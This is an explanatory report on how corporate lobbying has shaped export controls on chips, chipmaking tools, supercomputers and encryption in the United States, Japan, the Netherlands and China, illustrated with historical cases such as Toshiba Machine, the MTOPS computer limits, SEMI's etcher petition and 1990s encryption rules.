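# How Company Lobbying Shapes Export Controls on AI Technology in the United States, China, the Netherlands and Japan

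## What an export control consists of, and where companies can influence it

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government license. Controls on AI mostly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the chips that train and run AI models, the machines that make those chips, and occasionally the models themselves. Governments adopt these rules to keep rivals from gaining military strength, and increasingly to slow rivals' progress in computing. Companies that make these products lose sales when the rules tighten, so they lobby. Lobbying, in the broad sense, is any deliberate attempt to change a government decision, such as a visit by a hired lobbyist or a chief executive's phone call to a president.

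American companies design the leading AI chips and dominate the software that engineers use to lay out chips. The United States captures 72 percent of the value added in that software, according to *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition* (Leung, 2023). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Japanese companies make other equipment and materials that chip factories cannot easily do without. China buys large amounts of these products and is in practice the main target of American, Dutch and Japanese controls. It has had its own general export control law since 2020.

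### The parts of a control

Officials make eight choices when they write an export control, and a company can try to change one without changing the others. Suppose a company makes the Orrin, a fictional electron microscope that finds defects as small as 8 nanometers (billionths of a meter) on silicon wafers, and sells a third of its output to China.

The item list names the kinds of product that need a license. The Orrin, a wafer-inspection microscope, comes under control once officials add such microscopes to the list. The control threshold is the technical performance level at which a listed item needs a license. If officials set it at 10 nanometers or finer, the Orrin needs a license, but if they set it at 5, it does not. Country coverage determines which destinations require a license, so the maker might need one to ship an Orrin to China but not to Germany. End-use and end-user conditions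 depend on what the buyer does and who the buyer is. A Chinese university might be able to buy an Orrin freely, while a factory making chips for missiles or a company on a government blacklist could not. A license exception lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a license if it meets stated conditions, such as sending an Orrin to a trade fair in Shanghai and bringing it home within a month.

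For sales that do need a license, the review policy sets the licensing officers' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, the Orrin's maker should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review, officers weigh each sale on its facts. Officials also decide how the rule treats existing contracts and servicing, such as whether the maker can deliver the twelve Orrins that Chinese customers have already ordered and whether its engineers can repair machines already installed in China. Finally, they set the start date, and if the rule takes effect in ninety days, Chinese customers have that long to stock up on Orrins.

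A company that loses the argument over one part of a control can often make up for it in another. If officials put wafer-inspection microscopes on the list but set the threshold at 5 nanometers, they can announce a control while companies whose microscopes fall outside the threshold keep selling them. Officials also change less visible parts, such as how they review license applications and when a rule takes effect. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American dual-use rules, moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists other examples, including a rule on companies at least half-owned by blacklisted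 firms, which BIS delayed until November 2026 during trade talks with China.

### Who decides in each country

In the United States, BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), provides for item lists, lists of foreign buyers, licenses and exceptions. It also lets BIS notify a single company, without public rulemaking, that it needs a license for a named item or customer. Exporters call this notice an "is-informed" letter. Foreign direct product rules can extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so Dutch and Japanese companies follow U.S. policy about as closely as that of their own governments.

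Congress wrote several arguments that exporters favor into the law. The stated policy is to use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy," and officials must keep evaluating the effect on American competitiveness. The Commerce Department must also have a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable product from a country that does not control it makes the American control ineffective. But the Act exempts export control rules from the general federal requirement of public notice and comment, and from the usual court review of agency decisions. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and accept comments afterwards. The process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" is an exception and must include a comment period. A company that sues must generally argue that the government violated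 the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the Act.

The Dutch government works within the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, whose common control list mostly follows what governments agree in multilateral groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. But each member state grants or refuses its own licenses and may control additional items on grounds of public security. In the Netherlands, the minister responsible for foreign trade makes those decisions, so a company like ASML has reason to lobby in The Hague first and Brussels second. An exporter can object to an unfavorable licensing decision and then go to court under ordinary Dutch administrative law.

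Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers export controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Cabinet orders list the controlled goods and technologies, METI ordinances set the technical specifications, and METI issues the licenses. METI also promotes Japanese industry, so an equipment maker that wants a different specification deals with officials whose job includes supporting its business.

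China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs dual-use controls under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. The law allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, and countermeasures against countries that harm China by abusing export controls. An exporter whose application fails can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the resulting decision is final and cannot be challenged in court.

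### Why officials need companies, and how companies reach them

To set the Orrin's threshold sensibly, an official has to know how small a defect a military chip factory needs to detect, whether a rival in South Korea sells something as good, and whether the maker could use a software update to make the machine more sensitive after the sale. The maker knows most of this, but the official usually does not. BIS has about 500 people to administer controls on everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026), and a series of longtime officials left in the first year of President Trump's second term. The Act lets BIS demand information from exporters, but this helps only if its staff know what to ask for. BIS therefore relies on companies for the facts, and the companies choose which ones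 to provide.

Technical advisory committees formalize this dependence. Their members, drawn from industry and government, advise on the technical parameters of controls, without pay and under strict confidentiality, according to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page. BIS had six such committees when it published *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2023); by November 2026 its website listed two. Outsiders could once question officials in public sessions that ran for hours, but one session in September 2025 lasted 36 seconds, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). In that article, a former official recalled helpful advice from two freight forwarders who had dialed in, though Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, questioned whether BIS ever acted on what people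 said in the open sessions. BIS (2026) has since announced a committee meeting that people could join online. Limiting the public sessions probably hurt small exporters most, since large ones have other ways to reach officials.

The cheapest of those other ways is to submit a written comment on a rule. Research on federal rulemaking outside export control suggests that comments help business in particular. Yackee and a colleague examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced final rules while other commenters did not. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a change of substance. In export control, a change of wording can easily be a change of substance. For example, a "clarification" of how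 to measure resolution could take the Orrin out of the rule altogether.

Trade associations file comments for whole industries, so no single company stands out, but they can only ask for what their members agree on. Paid lobbyists try to influence Congress and the agencies, and American law requires them to file quarterly reports. One filing in ProPublica's database lists export controls alongside semiconductor subsidies and outbound investment. Because the law requires only a total payment for the quarter, the filing doesn't show how much went to each issue.

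Chief executives of the largest companies can bypass the agency and meet with a president or prime minister. A company can also sue, or redesign its product to fall outside a rule. The Orrin's maker, for example, could sell a version that resolves only 11 nanometers, just outside a 10-nanometer threshold, and officials would have to decide whether to write a new rule to cover it. A company can warn that it will move research or production abroad, a threat that carries more weight if it already has plants there. A company facing another country's rules can ask its own government to negotiate, which is probably the most effective way for a Dutch or Japanese firm to influence Washington.

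### Resisting, shaping and complying

A company resists a control when it tries to stop it, repeal it or make it ineffective. It shapes a control when it accepts that some rule is coming and tries to change parts of it. It complies when it follows the rule and changes its business to fit. The Orrin's maker would be resisting if it sued to strike the rule down, shaping if it asked for a 5-nanometer threshold and permission to keep servicing old machines, and complying if it stopped shipping and looked for customers in Europe. Large companies often do more than one of these at once, so the labels describe individual actions better than whole companies.

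The 11-nanometer Orrin is hard to classify because it complies with the law, but its maker may well mean it as resistance. Companies may also seek broader controls. One already under a control may press officials to extend it to foreign competitors, reasoning that if it must lose the Chinese market, its rivals should too.

### How to tell whether lobbying worked

The most direct evidence of a company's influence comes from comparing texts. If a draft rule sets the Orrin's threshold at 10 nanometers, the maker asks for 5 in a dated filing, and the final rule has 5, that is some evidence that the maker influenced the rule. The evidence is stronger if the request was specific, nobody else made it, and the agency's published explanation follows the company's reasoning. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, warn against relying on the White House budget office's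 record of whether a rule changed during review. That record is only a yes or a no, so a change in punctuation counts as much as a new threshold. They instead used plagiarism-detection software to compare drafts with final rules, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes.

Comparing the draft and final texts misses any influence that came before the draft. If the maker persuaded an advisory committee to drop a 10-nanometer limit before anyone wrote it down, the two texts will match even though the company influenced the rule.

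The main difficulty in attributing a control to lobbying is that the government may have wanted the same thing anyway. Officials may have chosen 5 nanometers because defense analysts concluded that coarser machines did not matter, or because an ally would not go further. Leung argues that the pursuit of national security can shape policy independently of interest groups, particularly when the outside threat is serious. A second difficulty is that if companies in one industry want different things, almost any outcome will match somebody's request. In Leung's data from the financial filings of 30 leading chip companies listed in the United States, firms with their own domestic factories wrote about China in less alarmed terms than firms that design chips and contract out the manufacturing.

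The effect of lobbying is easier to test on tariffs than on export controls, because the US government published both companies' requests and its decisions. When the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) let companies request exclusions for particular products. *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025) examines 52,746 requests, of which USTR granted 12.9 percent. It uses lobbying reports to identify which requesters had lobbied on these tariffs, then compares success rates while holding constant the tariff round, campaign giving, firm size, industry and other traits. Requests from companies that had lobbied were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to be approved, which roughly doubles the odds of a typical request. The smallest firms gained little or nothing from lobbying. USTR overwhelmingly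 rejected requests from companies with subsidiaries in China, whether or not they lobbied.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 applications under the same program, of which 14.6 percent were approved. They measured political spending in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so the tariffs could not have prompted it. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying expenditure, relative to the firm's assets, raised the probability of approval by 2.15 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, raised it by 3.94 points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. The two lobbying estimates look far apart largely because the earlier one measures the effect of lobbying on these tariffs at all, and this one measures the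 effect of how much a firm had spent on lobbying in general.

Eldes and colleagues think lobbying mainly showed USTR which firms the tariffs would hurt badly, since a company would not spend that money to avoid minor harm. Fotak and colleagues instead see an exchange of favors. Their evidence on party donations is hard to explain any other way, because giving to Democrats should not make a firm's information about its losses less persuasive. Neither study is an experiment, and firms that lobbied may have had better cases in ways the control variables do not capture.

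The most suggestive evidence for export controls comes from a separate program, in which the Commerce Department granted exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs under an inspector general's oversight. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals in that program. BIS is part of the same department, but nobody outside government can do the same study for export licenses because the 2018 Act keeps applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release serves the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain the files on request, but they may disclose confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

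## Machine tools, computers and chipmaking equipment, 1979 to 2016

The public cannot see export license files, but several older disputes produced audits, court cases and published findings that let outsiders compare what companies told the government with what officials later found.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the foreign availability test

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which met in Paris. Members kept a common list of controlled goods and technology and could stop a sale by a company in another member country, so a machine tool maker in Japan or Norway needed more than its own ministry's approval. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) attribute CoCom's end in 1994 partly to disagreement over which countries to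 control after the Cold War.

Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Members agree on control lists by consensus and tell each other about some sales and refusals, but each government decides on its own licenses. No member can veto another's sale, and no rule forbids "undercutting", or selling a product that another member has just refused to sell. An exporter can therefore lose an order to a competitor in an allied country that applies the same list less strictly, and can complain to its own government.

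American exporters already had a legal basis for that kind of complaint in Section 5(f) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which provided for foreign availability assessments. A product was considered available abroad if the controlled country could get it without restriction from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control no longer achieved its purpose. A Japanese product that needed a Japanese license did not clearly meet this test, because the Japanese government could refuse the license.

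A company or trade association started the process by submitting evidence. If the Commerce Department found the evidence sufficient, it published a notice inviting comments and had 120 days to complete its review. If the control came from a multilateral list, the State Department then had to persuade the other members to change it.

Exporters could point to real losses. Caterpillar, the construction equipment maker, lost a Soviet contract for 200 pipelaying machines, worth about $100 million, because of American sanctions (Multinational Monitor, 1987). In 1978 Caterpillar made 85 percent of Soviet purchases in its market. Six years later it made only about 15 percent, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu had taken most of the difference. Multinational Monitor also reported that in January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls cost the American economy 188,000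 jobs and $9 billion a year without much improving security. Within months, Congress learned of a sale that made it much harder to argue for looser controls.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1980 Soviet buyers were looking for machines that could cut submarine propellers quiet enough to escape detection. CoCom members could not legally sell them such machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, did so anyway, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* lists four giant five-axis milling machines that cost $10.7 million. The whole transaction was worth about $17 million. The sellers disguised the machines as drilling machines, and a Kongsberg representative told the Norwegian trade ministry that the controller was for less sophisticated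 equipment. All four machines were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

The sale became public in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) counted eight machines in all and reported that the Senate voted 92 to 5 in late June for an amendment banning imports from Toshiba. The ban would have shut the whole group out of a market worth $2.5 billion a year to it. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette recorder with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds.

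Toshiba spent millions of dollars on lobbyists. Senator Jake Garn, who led the push for sanctions, said he had "never seen a lobbying campaign so orchestrated at so many levels" (*Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*, Los Angeles Times). Japanese officials and legislators, Toshiba executives, Reagan administration officials and American distributors had approached him. Two of the lobbying firms did not register as foreign agents because they worked for Toshiba's American subsidiary, which the law treated as a U.S. company. American electronics companies that depended on Toshiba also opposed the ban, and industry officials said these companies' likely losses were making Congress reconsider.

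The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 was far milder than the Senate's amendment. For three years it banned imports from only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. It also barred federal agencies from buying from those two firms and both parent companies, with exceptions including existing contracts and spare parts. Toshiba could still sell to American consumers and businesses.

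The difference between the two texts is good evidence that the campaign reduced the punishment, though the Reagan administration also opposed the ban. Japan had meanwhile given Congress a reason to relent by tightening its export law and doubling its number of export investigators. Tokyo also banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, and a Japanese court fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

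The evidence for Toshiba's factual claims is mixed. The parent company said it had not known about the sale. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an American law firm traced the authorization to the top of Toshiba Machine, which fits the parent's account, but Toshiba had hired the firm to investigate. Critics also doubted that one subsidiary was the only offender. Congressional sources described secret intelligence reports that Toshiba had sold a chip factory to Czechoslovakia in 1979 and an assembly line to East Germany in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. These sources were anonymous and the reports concerned other sales, so they do not settle whether the parent knew about the sale of the propeller machines.

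Toshiba also said that the Soviets already had French equipment of this kind (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). Even if they did, Toshiba Machine's sale was still illegal, and the Soviets would have had little reason to buy more machines covertly if they already had enough good ones. The distributors' claim that a ban would cost 100,000 American jobs is doubtful too. That is one job for every $25,000 of Toshiba's American sales, which is plausible only if the figure includes workers at companies that used Toshiba parts. Many of those companies could probably have found other suppliers in time.

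### The computer speed limit

Few companies could build a submarine propeller mill, and the machine sold in 1984 was still highly capable years later. Computers became obsolete much faster. Officials rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of theoretical speed rather than performance on a particular job. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for exports above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised its threshold for a supercomputer to 1,500 MTOPS.

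The United States and Japan, then the two main producers of supercomputers, had coordinated their export controls since 1984. In 1993 Washington raised the agreement's control threshold to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) on its own. Tokyo protested and raised its threshold only to 1,500, so Japanese supercomputer makers, the main foreign competitors of American ones, faced stricter controls.

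In October 1995, President Clinton announced a larger change, which took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licenses, and tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 contained China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while military buyers needed one above 2,000. The government then raised the civilian limit five times, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson and to Commerce Department notices in the Federal Register (1999) and *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001).

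| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit therefore rose 27-fold in a little over six years. From October 2000 it applied to military buyers as well.

The 1995 decision rested heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that American-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread for any government to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study had collected information from computer companies but offered no empirical evidence or analysis for the claim that control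 was impossible. The study also did not assess what China or Russia could do with the machines, although that was part of the assignment. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect such data systematically. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers.

The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian, often without the intelligence needed to do so. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine over the illegal export of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and Sun's Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a license. The computer went back to the United States in November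 1997.

Representatives Floyd Spence and Ron Dellums proposed restoring some of the old controls through the annual defense bill. In June 1997 the Computer & Communications Industry Association urged Congress to vote no in *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports*, which called it futile to control technology that officials had found two years earlier to be widely available. Congress passed a version anyway in the defense act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. American officials had to check on the machines after delivery. A president who wanted to raise the notification level had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months.

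Computer makers, several of which were also fighting controls on encryption software, formed the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports in 1998. Its members included Apple, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Intel, according to testimony by its co-chair, Hoydysh (2000). He told an interviewer that most computer companies earned about half their revenue abroad (*Advocate Summary*). In January 1999, the coalition was increasing its lobbying budget, according to National Journal (1999). Commerce Secretary William Daley, often an ally, told computer executives that he first needed a strategy for the Cox report. The report, by a House committee, found that Chinese buyers were evading American computer controls and using the machines for military purposes.

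The committee published a declassified version of its report in May 1999, but Clinton still raised the limits in July. His reasons closely resembled the industry's. He said that business computers had become commodities, that European, Japanese and Asian companies could make them, and that controls would hurt exports without helping security (Clinton (1999)). The resemblance suggests that the companies influenced him, though he had been loosening computer controls since his first year in office and largely agreed with them.

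The coalition told the House Armed Services Committee that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were "widely available from U.S. and foreign manufacturers" (Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports' *CCRE Calls on House Armed Services Committee*). A year earlier, GAO had found little sign of foreign supply even at 2,000 MTOPS. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow American rules. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide reported no sales to tier 3 countries, though a German company had made several. Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. China's own machines ran at an estimated 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and Russia had probably never built one faster than 2,000.

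Commerce replied to GAO that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" and that what counted was whether a buyer could find a machine anywhere, whoever had made it. The statute uses a different test. If American computers are everywhere because the United States stopped restricting them, their availability is partly a result of the policy it is supposed to justify. By the statute's test, the industry's claim was wrong in 1998, or at least unproven.

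The companies were right about how fast the limits would go out of date. By 2004, off-the-shelf desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 civilian limit would have covered ordinary office machines. Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster that did the work of a large one. One industry lobbyist conceded that custom machines built for the Energy Department's weapons laboratories should stay under control (*Advocate Summary*), a narrower demand than abolishing the limit. Neither the companies nor the government had a good answer on military use. An Energy Department study in June 1998 concluded that China's nuclear program would gain more from such computers than any other country's, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

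Later increases in the limit tracked the products on sale. IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, welcomed the August 2000 increase, while the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports called it a short-term fix (*CCRE Welcomes Update of Computer Export Thresholds*). In January 2002 President Bush more than doubled the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly because of Intel's new Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of those processors ran at exactly that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change.

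The companies never got Congress to repeal the 1998 requirements, and the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. They had more success in changing the unit used to measure computer performance, which they and several expert panels considered obsolete. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new one, reportedly devised with the help of American industry. It counted a computer's high-precision calculations in trillions per second, adjusted for the type of processor. The United States switched to it in 2006. The President's justification for the new limit still did not fully meet the 1998 law's requirements, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

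### Plasma etching tools

Computer makers got most of what they wanted from presidents without passing the foreign availability test. The chip equipment industry did use the test, in the first formal assessment in more than 20 years.

BIS required a license to send China any anisotropic plasma dry etcher designed for features of 65 nanometers or less, if the machine also cut evenly enough across the wafer. These etchers use electrically charged gas to cut fine patterns into silicon wafers. "Anisotropic" means that they cut mainly straight down, so the walls of each trench stay steep. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, complained mainly about delay. Its head of advocacy said that foreign customers might hold slow and unpredictable licensing against American suppliers, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*.

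SEMI filed its petition on July 16, 2014, after years of discussion with officials. It claimed that Chinese companies already made enough comparable etchers to make the control pointless. That September, BIS published its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) and asked the public for the names and models of Chinese machines, their makers, production and sales figures, test data, and estimates of what the control cost American firms. It allowed 15 days for comments.

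Cooperation from AMEC, a Chinese etcher maker and SEMI member, "helped validate" the claim, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015). This helped AMEC's American competitors sell more easily in China, but AMEC may have valued an official American finding that its machines were as good as theirs.

In addition to considering the petition, BIS sent staff to visit a Chinese producer of etchers that met the control's specifications and a chip factory that was using a Chinese-made etcher. In February 2015 the agency announced that China could get enough comparable etchers from its own producers to make the control ineffective (Federal Register (2015)). The computer makers' case had been weaker because Japanese and German computers needed export licenses to reach China, whereas a Chinese factory could buy a Chinese etcher without any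 foreign government's approval.

SEMI had asked for a short-term license exception and then removal from the Wassenaar list, and it got both. In May 2015 BIS let exporters ship the etchers to civilian users in China without a license (BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015)). That December the Wassenaar members agreed to drop the entry, and BIS deleted it in September 2016, citing the foreign availability finding (BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016)). The whole process took 26 months. The evidence of influence is much stronger here than for the computer limits, because a single dated petition asked for a specific change and the agency justified that change with the reason the petitioner had given.

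SEMI's claim was right, as far as outsiders can tell. BIS checked it in person, but the published finding omits production figures and how far below 65 nanometers the Chinese machines could go. The second omission matters because the control covered every etcher at 65 nanometers or finer, including the most advanced American models, and Chinese machines that matched the American ones at 65 nanometers would not necessarily have matched them at 20.

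BIS and its partners could have lowered the limit on etchers instead of abolishing it. The same May 2015 rule lowered one of the limits on lithography machines, which print the patterns that etchers cut, from 95 nanometers to 45. This freed older machines and kept newer ones under control. Without the etcher limit, American companies could sell their best etchers to Chinese chipmakers with few restrictions until BIS began issuing new rules on chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

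## Encryption software, 1991 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American software companies could not petition for relief the way SEMI did. From 1996, the Commerce Department's rules made an exception for other software that foreign suppliers already offered, but not for encryption, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The companies instead argued to Congress and the White House that foreign suppliers already offered encryption software. Banks, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed the same rules for their own reasons.

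### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Governments and armies were the main users of cryptography for most of its history, and U.S. law still treated it as a military technology in the early 1990s. The U.S. Munitions List included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, and the State Department licensed their export under the same law as weapons, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

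The United States intercepts foreign communications to learn about military plans, terrorism and drug smuggling. A senior State Department official told the court in the Bernstein case that the spread of encryption would make it easier for the targets of this surveillance to hide information from the government. This argument holds even if some strong encryption is available abroad. Intelligence agencies benefit a lot if ordinary products come with weak encryption, because most people, probably including many criminals, use whatever their software provides.

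The internet made the rules hard to enforce. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators opened a criminal inquiry into him and dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges.

### Keys of 40, 56 and 128 bits

An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit doubles how many keys are possible. If the encryption method has no shortcut, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one and on average finds the right one after trying half of them.

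Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out what it cost in late 1995 to find an encryption key by trying possible values. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so the average search takes 550 billion attempts. A programmable chip on a $400 card could test 30 million keys a second and find the key in about five hours, at a cost of eight cents. A search for a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, so the same card would need 38 years. But a company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find a 56-bit key in three hours, for $38. On the same hardware, a 128-bit key would take 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, times as long to find as a 56-bit key.

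| Key length | Keys to try, on average | $400 card | $300,000 of custom chips | $300 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 5 hours | 0.18 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| 56 bits | 36 quadrillion | 38 years | 3 hours | 12 seconds |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^23 years | 2 × 10^18 years | 2 × 10^15 years |

No budget would have been enough to find a 128-bit key by trying every possible one within the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years. Encrypting with 128 bits took hardly more computing than encrypting with 40, so companies had no technical reason to sell the weaker version.

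The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, paid for the meeting at which the cryptographers did this work and, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), hired them. The funding matters less here than it would for a sales forecast, since anyone could check the arithmetic. Two French graduate students had already broken Netscape's 40-bit encryption in a few days with idle computers at their school. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. That was much slower than the cryptographers had estimated for a similar sum, but still fast enough to concern banks.

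### The government's offers

In the mid-1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. The State Department approved 56-bit keys case by case, for uses such as financial transactions.

The Clinton administration proposed an alternative in 1993, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. No eavesdropper of the time could search that many keys, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. Few people bought the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could run it without sending the data that police needed to look up the key.

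The Clinton administration's next offer dropped the chip but kept the spare key. In November 1996, Clinton justified it by saying that encryption mattered to the economy and had many legitimate uses, but that criminals who used it could threaten Americans (White House, 1996). The next month, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the Munitions List except products designed for military use. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, took over licensing for the removed products. It let companies export encryption of any key length if the product was "recoverable", meaning that an authorized person could access a spare key. For two years, companies could also export non-recoverable 56-bit products if they submitted plans to build recoverable ones.

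The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that this would create a worldwide surveillance system without privacy safeguards (CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996)). Key recovery also hurt sales. A government advisory subcommittee found in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

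The administration soon began to loosen its export controls. In September 1998 Vice President Gore announced that companies could export strong encryption to protect financial, health, medical and electronic commerce data, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). That December the bureau stopped requiring business plans for recoverable products. In the same month the Wassenaar members agreed to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They also ended a general exemption for mass-market software, which brought stronger programs under control in countries that had not previously restricted them.

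A year later the administration lifted most of the remaining controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), an interim final rule, took effect on January 14, 2000. It expanded License Exception ENC to let companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer after a single technical review. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of a complete request, the company could ship. Retail products, which customers could use without much help from the seller, could go to foreign governments too.

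The rule treated published source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, even more generously. Anyone could post encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as commercial users did not have to pay a fee or royalty for products they built with it. The author only had to send the bureau the web address or a copy, and did not have to screen foreign visitors. Foreign companies could build and sell their own products from the code without an American review. A control on a program has little force once anyone can copy its source code, so this provision probably did more than the license exception to make a return to the old limits impractical.

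### Companies, cryptographers and Congress

Export controls on encryption were opposed by groups that otherwise had little in common. Software companies wanted foreign customers, banks needed to protect payments, civil liberties groups wanted communications to stay private, and cryptographers wanted to publish their research. In the Bernstein case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Human Rights Watch, the National Association of Manufacturers and the conservative Free Congress Foundation signed the same brief. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software, signed a separate brief.

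Companies also had a reason to speak through trade associations. Vendors told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had "considerable incentive" not to complain publicly because export officials controlled their licenses.

The council's 1996 report came from a committee chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, whose members included lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence backgrounds. According to *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the committee judged that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harms. It recommended allowing exports of the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard and relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. When the administration offered to allow 56-bit exports later that year, it made the recovery plans a condition.

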